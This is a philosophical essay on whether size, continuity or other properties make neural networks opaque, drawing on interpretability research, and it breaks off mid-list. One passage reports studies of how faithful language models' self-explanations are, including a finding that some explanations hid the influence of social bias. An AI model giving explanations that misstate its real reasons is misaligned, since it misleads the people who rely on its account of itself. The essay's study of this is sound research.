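Some claims about neural networks are easiest to read as claims about what contributes to opacity, rather than what is sufficient for it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) attributes the opacity of trained networks "in large part" to their very high dimensionality and non-linearity, along with the partly random, error-driven process that sets their weights. This doesn't imply that any one of these would be enough. Stein and Raidl ask only what "contributes" to learning opacity. A small,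 transparent decision tree that has one of these properties doesn't refute such claims, just as a person who eats sweets and has healthy teeth doesn't refute the claim that sweets contribute to tooth decay.

The claim that a property is a needed part of some sufficient combination is harder to refute than the claim that it is sufficient by itself, but evidence can still count against it. To test whether continuity is a needed part of what makes a certain network opaque, engineers can remove the continuity and keep the rest. Søgaard rejected this removal test, and for the reason he gives, it is a poor way to show that a property is harmless. But if removing continuity makes the network transparent, continuity must have been a needed part of whatever made it opaque.

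Søgaard's claim that binarising a network would not make it transparent does not follow from continuity being insufficient for opacity. Clearing away flammable material can prevent a fire, even though flammable material isn't sufficient for one. Søgaard's claim also requires something that binarisation leaves in place, such as size, to be sufficient for opacity without continuity. His advice against relying on binarisation therefore depends on his verdict that size is sufficient, which a single large model that experts can explain would refute.

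## Size and high dimensionality

Søgaard argues that size is sufficient for inference-opacity because people cannot hold a million parameters in short-term memory at once. Even telling whether two networks compute the same function can be hard. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the outputs unchanged, and a layer of ten units has more than 3.5 million possible orders.

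Naive Bayes is the hard case for this argument, because anyone can read each likelihood without looking at the others. Søgaard replies with the example of a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A positive review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a crude explanation of the result is that the four outweigh the two. A review of 100 words might contain eight and four. As reviews get longer, the number of words that matter soon exceeds what short-term memory can hold. Sometimes a few words account for the result, and a computer can find them quickly, but often no such small set exists. His other example is a decision tree with thousands or millions of nested if-else rules, in which most people would get lost.

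The film example is weaker than it looks. The reviews grow, but the number of parameters stays the same: a classifier with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 20,000 likelihoods, one per word and class, whether it reads 50 words or 5,000. Positive words also outnumber negative ones by two to one at every length, so "twice as many positive words as negative ones" explains the long reviews about as well as the short ones. Søgaard needs a case where such a summary fails, such as a review with 2,000 relevant words that all have different small effects and nearly cancel out. An expert could still say that the words, taken together, are more typical of positive reviews, but this wouldn't help anyone predict the next result, because it is true of nearly every review the classifier calls positive.

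The training of the same classifier is easy to explain, because all 20,000 likelihoods come from counting. Søgaard concludes that size is not sufficient for training-opacity, because an expert can trace any parameter of a large Naive Bayes classifier or decision tree to statistics of the training data, even if she could not have predicted the whole model.

This seems right, but it appears to weaken the argument about inference. Training counts as explained here because one rule covers all the parameters ("each is a relative frequency"), even though nobody could memorise the results. If a model's predictions also followed one rule that covered all its parameters, they should count as explained too.

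### A million equal votes

Some large models do follow such a rule. Take a single unit with a million inputs, each either +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". All million weights are 1, the bias is 0, and the unit outputs "yes" if the sum is positive. This is a majority vote, so anyone can say why, in general, it outputs "yes": more than half of the inputs are "yes". The unit is not inference-opaque by Søgaard's definition, so size alone is not sufficient for inference-opacity.

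The definition concerns the reason behind an output, which a person can understand without being able to add up a million inputs by hand. Similarly, people understand why a candidate won an election without being able to count the ballots themselves.

A better objection is that the model has one parameter, repeated a million times. That would be fair if engineers had forced all the weights to be equal. But if training set each weight separately and they all happened to equal 1, the model has a million parameters on the usual count, which is the one Søgaard uses. Counting them as one measures how much information the parameters contain rather than how many there are.

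Søgaard could also say that the example is contrived, since his test adds each property "in the most natural way" and nearly all large trained models have unequal weights. But in that case, their irregular weights are part of what makes these models opaque.

The explanation "the majority wins" can still work when the weights are only roughly equal. Suppose a million weights vary between 0.9 and 1.1, and 55% of the inputs are "yes". Those inputs add at least 0.9 × 550,000 = 495,000 to the sum, and the others subtract at most 1.1 × 450,000 = 495,000. Above 55%, the output must be "yes", and below 45% it must be "no", so the explanation can only be wrong in between. If the weights are arbitrary, with some large, some tiny and some negative, there may be no such rule, and describing the model may require listing them all, even though it has the same number of parameters as the models with equal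 or roughly equal weights.

### The length of the shortest description

These cases differ in Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. A majority vote takes about one line of code, but a program for a vote with a million arbitrary weights has to contain the weights.

Rao (2025) applies this measure to explanations in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. He treats an explanation as a second function that approximates the model, and asks how small its error can be if its complexity is at most k bits. If k is less than the model's complexity, the explanation must be wrong on some inputs. If it matched the model on every input, its shortest program would also compute the model, so the model's complexity would be at most k.

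A counting argument shows that few functions have short descriptions. There are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of up to k bits, so at most that many functions can be described in k bits or fewer. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2^20, or about a million, possible input combinations, and there are 2^(2^20) ways to assign a "yes" or "no" to each of them. Almost all of these functions therefore need a description of around a million bits. The argument doesn't establish how inaccurate a shorter explanation must be. For the vote with slightly unequal weights, for example, a one-line explanation is wrong only in some close contests.

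Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result that also takes the model's performance into account. Leaving out some small terms, it reads:

average of −log Q(y|x) + average length of explanation ≥ average of C(y|x)

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output y for the input x, so the first term is small for a good model. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, so it is large when the task is complex. A completely faithful explanation of a good model of a complex task must therefore be long. An explanation is completely faithful if one could compute the model's output probabilities from it. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the inequality, so the same limit would apply to a system with very few parameters that did the task equally well.

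Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation can be easy to follow if it is regular, such as the string "01" repeated a million times. They answer that a one-line program produces the same string, so a short explanation exists. A million equal weights also have a short explanation.

Their theorem rules out less than its name suggests. A program can always print the output directly, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of the output. For a network that only answers "yes" or "no", that is a few bits, so the inequality does not rule out a short and completely faithful explanation. It is more restrictive for systems that write essays or draw images, because their outputs are longer.

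A short description may also be useless. Suppose engineers set a network's million weights with a random-number generator and write down the generator's starting value. The instruction to run the generator from that value is then a very short description of the network, but it would not help anyone explain why a certain X-ray leads to a certain output. Suzuki and Wang claim only that an explanation has to be short for people to understand it, not that being short is enough.

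The property behind inference-opacity is therefore more likely to be the length of the shortest description that a person can use to explain what the model does and why, in terms she already understands. Nobody can measure this length directly, as they can count a model's parameters. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable in general, so experts who fail to find a short description cannot conclude that none exists.

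### Parameters, inputs and steps

Søgaard treats high dimensionality, meaning a large number of inputs, as a form of size. The number of parameters, the number of inputs and the number of computing steps usually grow together, but they can come apart:

| Model | Parameters or entries | Inputs | Steps for one output | Short general description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 million | 1 million | About 1 million | Yes |
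| Vote with arbitrary weights | 1 million | 1 million | About 1 million | Probably not |
| Tree that sorts postcodes by delivery office, in numerical blocks | 10,000 | 1 | About 14 | Yes |
| Tree with a random answer for each combination of inputs | About 1 million | 20 | 20 | No |

The two votes differ only in the last column, so none of the three counts shows whether a model has a short description.

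The number of steps matters more when someone asks about a single output. Following an input through a million rules can take a million questions if the rules form one long chain, but it takes 20 if they form an evenly branching tree. Even 20 may be too many to keep in mind. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compares trees of at most 4 levels with trees of up to 20, and reports that explanations from the deeper trees had well over the five to nine items that earlier research suggested as the limit for human understanding. The deeper trees were also less accurate.

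The number of operations a model performs can differ between inputs. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes a decision tree that takes 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. The number of operations can also be much larger than the number of parameters. Suzuki and Wang point out that large language models and image generators use the same parameters many times.

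The number of inputs can itself make a function harder to explain. Rao shows that for functions whose output cannot change too abruptly, the complexity of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, if we divide the range of each input into ten parts and describe the function separately in every cell, two inputs require 100 descriptions and six require a million. But this result concerns the whole class of such functions, and individual members can be much simpler, such as the sum of a million inputs.

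### What people can work through

Experiments support part of Søgaard's claim, since people do find larger models harder to work through. Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 online participants to calculate the output of three models by following written steps. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid) and a very small neural network, all with between two and five inputs. The participants then had to say what the output would be after a small change to the input, without filling in the calculation again. These are the results for the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried:

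| Model | Correct output | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns, so the participants did no better than chance on changes to the neural network. Some spent more than half an hour on its calculation. Accuracy on the trees fell as the number of operations rose, but there was no clear trend within the other two kinds of model. Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle above about 100 operations, but they could not tell whether the number of operations or the kind of model caused the difficulty, because only the networks needed that many.

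Some kinds of complexity also slow people down more than others. In Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, participants used lists of rules to recommend food or medicine to imaginary aliens. Each extra line added about one second to their response time, and each newly defined concept added about six. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. Only 52 to 70 of the 150 recruits in each experiment remained in the analysis, mostly because the others failed the practice questions, so the results may not hold for people who find such rules difficult.

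Lage and colleagues also mention the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but that a single item can be a large, familiar unit. The string CIAFBINSA has nine letters, but only three items for someone who recognises the names of three American agencies. This is relevant to Søgaard's argument because an expert who recognises a million equal weights as a majority vote has only one item to remember. The limit on memory therefore doesn't imply a limit on the number of parameters. The slower responses to new concepts suggest that such units help most when people already know them.

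In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the number of inputs to a linear model while keeping its predictions the same. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the model's help. Some saw a model with two inputs and others a model with eight, and some in each group also saw the weights. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the eight-input model were worst, worse even than participants who saw no weights.

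Seeing the weights could also do harm. The model's price for an apartment with three bathrooms and only one bedroom was far too high, and participants who could see the weights corrected it less than the others did. The difference almost disappeared when participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

The number of inputs may matter less for other tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affects how well people pick the more accurate of two models.

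These experiments show that eight visible weights can be too many for a layperson to use well. The result may not extend to an expert using software to study a million weights, and participants mostly had to reproduce or predict particular outputs rather than explain the model in general.

### Larger language models

Recent measurements do not consistently show that explanation methods work less well as language models grow. We would expect this decline if size gradually made models more opaque.

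*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a preprint, compares circuits, the sets of components that carry out particular tasks inside a network, in two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Venkatesh looked for these circuits by switching off attention heads, the components that pass information from one word to another. The fewer heads it takes to destroy 80% of a model's performance on a task, the more concentrated the circuit is. The tasks included continuing a repeated sequence and recalling facts that all the models in a family knew.

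| Model | Parameters | Heads for repeated sequences | Heads for shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 6 | 1 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model has more concentrated circuits than a Pythia model with a fifth of its parameters. Venkatesh attributes this to a design in which several heads share part of their calculation, but acknowledges that the families also differ in their training data and methods. The counts also depend on the test. When Venkatesh used all the facts that each model knew, the largest Pythia model needed only 4 heads instead of 93. Nor is a low count an explanation. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the crucial heads for facts are in the first layer, where a failure can disrupt everything that comes later without showing how the model works.

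Other methods that look inside models give a mixed picture too:

- Cross-layer transcoders are additional networks that researchers train to restate a model's internal calculations in terms of more readable features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), their cost grows with the square of the model's depth and width, and how faithful they remain in large models is still an open question.
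- LIME explains an output by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) cites a comparison of four language models with 22 to 304 million parameters, in which its explanations became more faithful with size but no more plausible to people.
- *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tested models with a built-in module for human-understandable concepts. All four of its measures of interpretability improved as the computing power for training rose a thousandfold. The largest model had 8 billion parameters.

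Language models can also explain their own answers in words. Such an explanation is called faithful if it matches what drove the answer. Researchers often test this by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) covered 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters and found that faithfulness improved with size within each model family. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the share of faithful explanations rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

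However, *Lie to Me* (2026) found almost no relation between faithfulness and the number of parameters in use across 12 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56% and 81%. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one on two-digit multiplication and found that the larger one was no more faithful, though this is a single comparison.

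*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) may help reconcile some of these results. It measured how much a model's explanations help a second model predict the first one's behaviour. The benefit rose with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. The paper suggests that weak models explain themselves poorly, and that size matters little above a modest level of ability. However, it notes that *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite trend, with larger models doing worse.

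By these measures, then, a larger language model is not reliably harder to explain than a smaller one. A defender of Søgaard could reply that differences among these models prove little because all of them are far too large to understand. Even the smallest has 22 million parameters, and nobody has explained in general how any of them works. This reply is fair, but it also means the measurements can't support Søgaard's claim.

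### Short summaries and faithful ones

Søgaard suggests that people who want to understand a large network should summarise it, and compares this to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out most of the story, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. Research on automatic summaries of texts has found that they contain more unsupported statements as they become more abstract. For a network f and a simpler approximation g, the aim is to make the following sum as small as possible:

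discrepancy between g and f + λ · size of g

The number λ sets how much weight brevity gets relative to accuracy. Engineers who want a very short summary choose a large λ and accept more errors. Rao's question of how small the error can be for a given complexity concerns the same trade-off.

Pruning shrinks a network by removing parameters that contribute little. Some methods remove 95% of a network's parameters with only a small loss of performance, but as Søgaard points out, far too many remain for anyone to hold in mind. Reducing a million parameters to Miller's seven items would require removing 99.9993% of them. Whether sparse networks are easier to explain, however, depends on more than the number of parameters.

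Distillation, which Søgaard calls uptraining, trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. He takes its successes as proof of concept that much smaller models can often summarise the behaviour of very large ones. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion about size. If a small, understandable model gave the same output as a large network for every input, an expert could use it to explain why the large network gives its outputs. The large network would then not be inference-opaque, or at least not to an expert who had the small one.

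In practice, a small model that imitates a large one is rarely a perfect copy, and it may agree with the original on ordinary inputs but not on unusual ones. It may also still be too large to understand. Saliency maps are far smaller, since they act like a linear model with one weight per input, but Søgaard cites research that finds them unreliable.

The trade-off is much better for some models than for others. A one-line summary of the vote with nearly equal weights is wrong only in close contests, but a short summary of a vote with arbitrary weights may be wrong about a large share of the inputs. Explaining only part of a model's behaviour can improve the trade-off. Rao shows that explanations for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than explanations for all of them, and Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts that matter for the application.

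### Doctors have large brains too

Søgaard asks what people are comparing networks with when they call them opaque. The alternative to a network is often a human expert. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. A new patient, Eric, also has bushy eyebrows and complains of shallow breathing at night. When Mary diagnoses him with sleep apnoea, he suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. Mary may not know whether they did, because people are often wrong about their own reasons, and nobody can print out what happened in her brain as they could with a network.

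It is just as hard to find out how Mary came to think as she does. She has forgotten many of her patients, and nobody recorded the order in which she saw them. Engineers can at least store a network's complete training history. Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than humans in practice, though he allows that there may be other reasons to prefer a human doctor, such as the doctor's legal status or the patient's dignity.

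This comparison gives some support to the argument from size. Søgaard says that even if a perfect scanner recorded everything Mary's neurons did, an explanation in terms of billions of neurons would not be useful. But a brain, like a deep network, is also non-linear and learns from one experience after another, so the example can't show that the number of neurons makes her opaque.

Rather than use a scanner, Eric would do better to ask Mary to diagnose pairs of imaginary patients who differ only in their eyebrows, and see whether her answers change. Matton and colleagues tested language models in much the same way, by changing one concept in a question and comparing the effect on the answer with the model's stated reasons. In a task about social bias, they found explanations that hid the influence of bias. Tests like these need no account of individual neurons or weights, so they work on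 a brain or network of any size. Eric would learn whether his eyebrows mattered, but not how Mary diagnoses patients in general.

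## Small models that resist explanation

Søgaard has found no small inference-opaque models in the literature, so he hypothesizes that none exist. He has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity, because he would have to examine every other possible source.

If someone found a small opaque model, we would know that some property other than a large number of parameters, or several such properties together, is enough to make a model opaque. We couldn't tell which from the example.

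Søgaard doesn't say how small a small model is, but 50,000 parameters are clearly too many for him.

### Two ways to add on a clock

The best-understood candidate is a network that learned modular addition, the kind used for hours on a clock, where eight plus six is two because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to add numbers from 0 to 112, with the count returning to 0 at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to add nearly all the others correctly.

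They found that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds angles:

1. It turns a and b into the angles w·a and w·b, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines these using rules from trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

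With k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their ranking. The network avoids this by using five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

Nobody could see this in a printout of the weights. Nanda and colleagues used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves, and found that only a few frequencies mattered. When they removed the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its output scores.

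*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which Nanda and Chan co-wrote, calls the method "completely understandable", but *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that fully understanding how transformers do modular addition remains challenging, particularly in theory. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) says that exact analysis is likely to be difficult for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because not all of them have a known formula of this sort.

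By my count, the layer sizes that Nanda and colleagues report give this network about 227,000 parameters, so it is too large to refute Søgaard's hypothesis. It is a much better counterexample to his claim that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, because experts can explain, in general, why this large network gives the answers it does.

A second group of researchers found that similar networks can use a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add numbers that start again at 59. They call the method above the Clock. Some of their networks instead used what they call the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice of the circle it lies in. The scores are:

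Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so the halfway point is the centre of the circle and the factor is zero. The same happens with 2 and 8, although their sum is 10 rather than 8. The networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite each other.

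An expert who knew only about the Clock could easily have misdescribed a Pizza network, because both networks place the numbers on circles and add perfectly. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by measuring whether the scores depended on the distance between a and b. When they isolated each of the main circles in turn in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

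Zhong and colleagues didn't explain all their networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the detailed analysis of these was left for later. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the networks that failed it may have come close. Still, they could explain some networks but not others of the same design trained on the same task, so the difference doesn't seem to come from the number of parameters.

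Søgaard could reply that all these networks are easy to explain, because they output the sum of a and b. If knowing that rule counts as an explanation, experts can explain a network of any size whose rule they know. If they also need to know how the network applies the rule, many of these networks had not been explained when Zhong and colleagues published their results, though Nanda's had. Neither standard supports the claim that every large model is opaque.

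### Thousands of explanations for 25 parameters

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each and has 25 parameters.

They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value matched the unit's activity on the test data. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or 45,543 in total.

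In the second, they started with two formulas for XOR and looked for units that could carry the intermediate results. To test each match between units and results, they ran the network on one input, copied the value of the chosen units into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each formula.

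As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and the network from 15 parameters to 51, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. With the first method, no network had exactly one explanation. These are undercounts because they exclude the denser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

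Many of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, a unit can be read as either an OR gate or a copy of its first input. The unit's two inputs stand for "not both" and "neither", so the readings differ only when "not both" is false and "neither" is true. No input to the network can produce that state. An experimenter could force the units into it, so the readings aren't equivalent, but they give the same results whenever the network runs normally.

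Even the nine-parameter XOR network with two hidden units has more than one explanation. Its first hidden unit counts the 1s in the input, but one can also read it as an OR gate by treating any positive value as "true". Both explanations account for the outputs, and the network is about as transparent as a network can be, so having several explanations is not sufficient for inference-opacity.

Søgaard could add that anyone can trace all four inputs through 25 parameters with pencil and paper. This would explain the outputs but not which algorithm the network uses, so someone who wants to know the algorithm may still find the network opaque. But there may be no single right answer about which algorithm it uses. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that make the same predictions. They leave open whether an explanation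 has to be unique, or only good enough to predict and control what the network does.

### A rule with eight entries

A better candidate for a small opaque model is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change together according to one rule. In Rule 30, each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

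Starting from a single 1, the first four steps are:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

At step 2, for example, the middle cell becomes 0 because it and its left neighbour were both 1, and 1 XOR 1 is 0. The whole rule fits in a table with eight entries, one for each combination of three cell values.

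Suppose someone uses Rule 30 as a classifier. The input is a row of 2,049 cells, and the output is the middle cell after 1,024 steps. Computing the output takes 1,024² updates (about a million). Each update is trivial to check, but people can't tell from a list of them what kind of row leads to a 1. If experts can't describe such rows either, the classifier is inference-opaque even though it has only eight parameters.

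The obvious reply is that a million updates make a large model. Søgaard says much the same about long chains of ReLUs, which he thinks are hard to follow only because they are long. But this changes the meaning of size from the number of parameters to the number of steps, and the number of steps isn't sufficient either. Two other rules have the same number of table entries, inputs and updates as Rule 30:

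| Rule | New cell | Middle cell after 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 254 | left OR centre OR right | 1 if any of the 2,049 cells was 1 |
| 90 | left XOR right | XOR of the first and last cells |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | No obvious short description |

After two steps of Rule 90, a cell depends only on the cells two places to its left and right, because its own old value enters twice and cancels out. This distance doubles each time the number of steps doubles. Someone who didn't notice the pattern would probably find Rule 90 as opaque as Rule 30.

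Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), relies on the idea of computational irreducibility, which applies to processes whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running them. Rule 30 is a standard example of a process that seems irreducible. It could still have a shortcut, since failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. But experts' failure to find a shortcut for the classifier is enough to make it opaque to them.

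### Small models trained by trial and error

Nobody trained Rule 30, so Søgaard could say that it isn't a machine-learning model. Wolfram's own examples avoid this objection because they are trained. Each is a grid of cells in which every position follows one of two simple rules, such as AND or XOR of two neighbouring cells in the previous row. Training changes the rule at one random position at a time and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

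This crude method works. Wolfram wanted a pattern that would survive for exactly 30 steps, and he got one after 1,705 attempted changes. After 50,000 attempted changes, another grid learned to approximate a simple function with a few jumps. When he looked at pictures of the trained grids, he saw no identifiable mechanism and concluded that they just "happen to work".

He also looked for the smallest grids of AND and XOR that compute a single update of Rule 30, and saw no obvious structure in those. He then built another grid from a formula:

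left XOR centre XOR right XOR (centre AND right)

This grid is much larger, but a reader can follow it with a diagram of the formula. Making a model smaller can therefore make it harder to read, so shrinking a network may not be enough to make it transparent.

These examples are weaker evidence of opacity than they may seem. Wolfram judged the grids mostly by eye, and Nanda's network also looked like a jumble until he and his colleagues used Fourier analysis. The smallest grids for functions of three inputs need no more than about 15 rule choices, so a patient reader could trace all eight possible inputs. The larger grids are better candidates for opacity, but Wolfram didn't show that they can't be explained. He argues that irreducible processes generally have no high-level explanation, but he allows for "pockets" that do. Nanda's network could be one of these pockets, and it is hard to know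 in advance how common they are.

If some of the larger grids are opaque, continuous values and gradient descent can't be the reason, because these grids have neither.

### Minutes or months of inspection

Whether any of these models refutes the hypothesis depends on how long experts are allowed to spend inspecting them. The "inspection" in Søgaard's definition could last ten minutes or a year.

If an inspection lasts minutes, the 227,000-parameter modular-addition network is opaque, as Søgaard would expect. But so are the Rule 30 classifier and probably many trained networks with a few hundred parameters, so his hypothesis about small models is false. If an inspection can include months of research, the hypothesis is more likely to be true, because experts may eventually explain many small models that look opaque at first. But they have also explained the modular-addition network, so size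 is not sufficient for opacity. Søgaard could allow more time for small models than for large ones, but there seems to be no good reason to.

Some small models remain unexplained even after longer research. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems safe, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that learned simple algorithmic tasks. According to the website 4o4-ai, the largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. ARC doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the collection.

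These are probably the best candidates so far for small, trained networks that are inference-opaque. But ARC asks for a full understanding, which may be much more than Søgaard's definition requires. An expert might be able to explain why a network generally gives the right answer but not why it makes its mistakes.

Some of the networks are also recurrent (they apply the same weights repeatedly), so Søgaard could again blame the length of the calculation. He could also say that 1,408 parameters are too many for short-term memory, and so not small. But 32 parameters are also too many, and ARC's researchers apparently understand a network of that size. If "small" only covered models with about seven parameters, the hypothesis might well be true, but it would apply to almost none of the models that people find opaque.

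## Continuity and non-linearity

Wolfram's grids are a problem for the view that continuous values make networks opaque. The view still has some appeal, because most people reason more easily with separate symbols than with real numbers, and many methods for explaining networks turn continuous values into rules, words or named concepts. Søgaard replies that other methods, such as saliency maps, leave the values continuous, and that many explanations in the natural sciences are continuous too.

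### Small models with continuous values

Søgaard's main counterexample is the small Naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies probabilities in a way anyone can follow. Someone could object that probabilities are a special case because they are familiar from everyday life. Søgaard answers that other linear models, such as logistic regression, can also be interpreted probabilistically, but this only adds more models to the special case. A better answer is a formula that uses real numbers but no probabilities and still isn't opaque, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 1.8 and add 32).

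Søgaard also mentions a decision tree that classifies people by whether they are both above a certain height and older than 15. His last example is the regression tree, which outputs a number, such as a price, instead of a class. These trees are weaker counterexamples, because the height-and-age tree immediately turns both measurements into yes-or-no answers, and a regression tree with four leaves can output only four different numbers. Someone who thinks continuity causes opacity could argue that these trees remove the continuity before it can make them opaque.

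The training of these models is also easy to explain. Naive Bayes gets its probabilities by counting, and each leaf of a regression tree usually stores the average target value of the training examples that reach it. So continuity is not sufficient for either kind of opacity.

### Networks with only two values

Engineers can also take the continuity out of a network. In a binary neural network, every weight and every unit's output is either +1 or −1, which saves memory and power. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the sign function, which outputs +1 for positive sums and −1 for negative ones. Chan, Tarraf and colleagues (2026), in *From Constraints to Causality*, give an example with six weights:

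h1 = sign(x2 − x1)

h2 = sign(x1 − x2)

y = sign(−h1 − h2)

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

This network computes XOR again, with −1 in place of 0, and takes about as much effort to read as the nine-parameter network with ReLUs. The first hidden unit is −1 only when x1 is the larger input, the second only when x2 is, and the output is +1 when either unit is −1. The result depends on the convention that sign(0) is +1, which isn't in the weights. If sign(0) were −1, all four outputs would flip.

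Chan and colleagues show how such a network reaches an output by translating it into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as the calculation proceeds. They then compare two runs in which x1 stays at −1 while x2 changes from −1 to +1. The sum in the first hidden unit rises from 0 to 2, which doesn't change that unit's output, but the sum in the second falls from 0 to −2, which flips that unit and therefore the network's output.

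The diagram for these six weights has 66 places and 60 transitions. In *Eventizing Traditionally Opaque Binary Neural Networks as 1-safe Petri net Models*, Tarraf, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a version that also covers training, which has 92,211 elements, including the arrows. They estimate that networks for recognising spoken keywords, handwritten digits or small photographs would need between 1.1 and 6.8 billion elements. Discrete values make it possible to list every step as a separate event, but the list for networks of that size would be too long for anyone to survey.

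Researchers disagree about whether binary networks, whose units take only two values, are easier to understand. Tarraf and colleagues call them largely opaque and attribute this partly to their discreteness, since a small change to an input or a weight can abruptly flip a unit. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) argues that binary networks are easier to explain because logical formulas can represent them, though it acknowledges that they need considerably more units to reach an acceptable accuracy.

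SHAP is a popular method that divides a model's output among its inputs. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove that exact SHAP scores can be computed efficiently for binary networks of limited width, but that computing them is intractable even for a single sigmoid unit with continuous weights. Binary networks can therefore be easier for software to analyze, but a person would find one written as a logical formula with a million terms no easier to read than a million weights.

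Some explanation tools work worse on binary networks. Widdicombe and Julier (2021), in *Gradient-Based Interpretability Methods and Binarized Neural Networks*, compared saliency maps for five binary and five ordinary image classifiers:

- The simplest method uses the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. Its maps looked much the same for both kinds of network.
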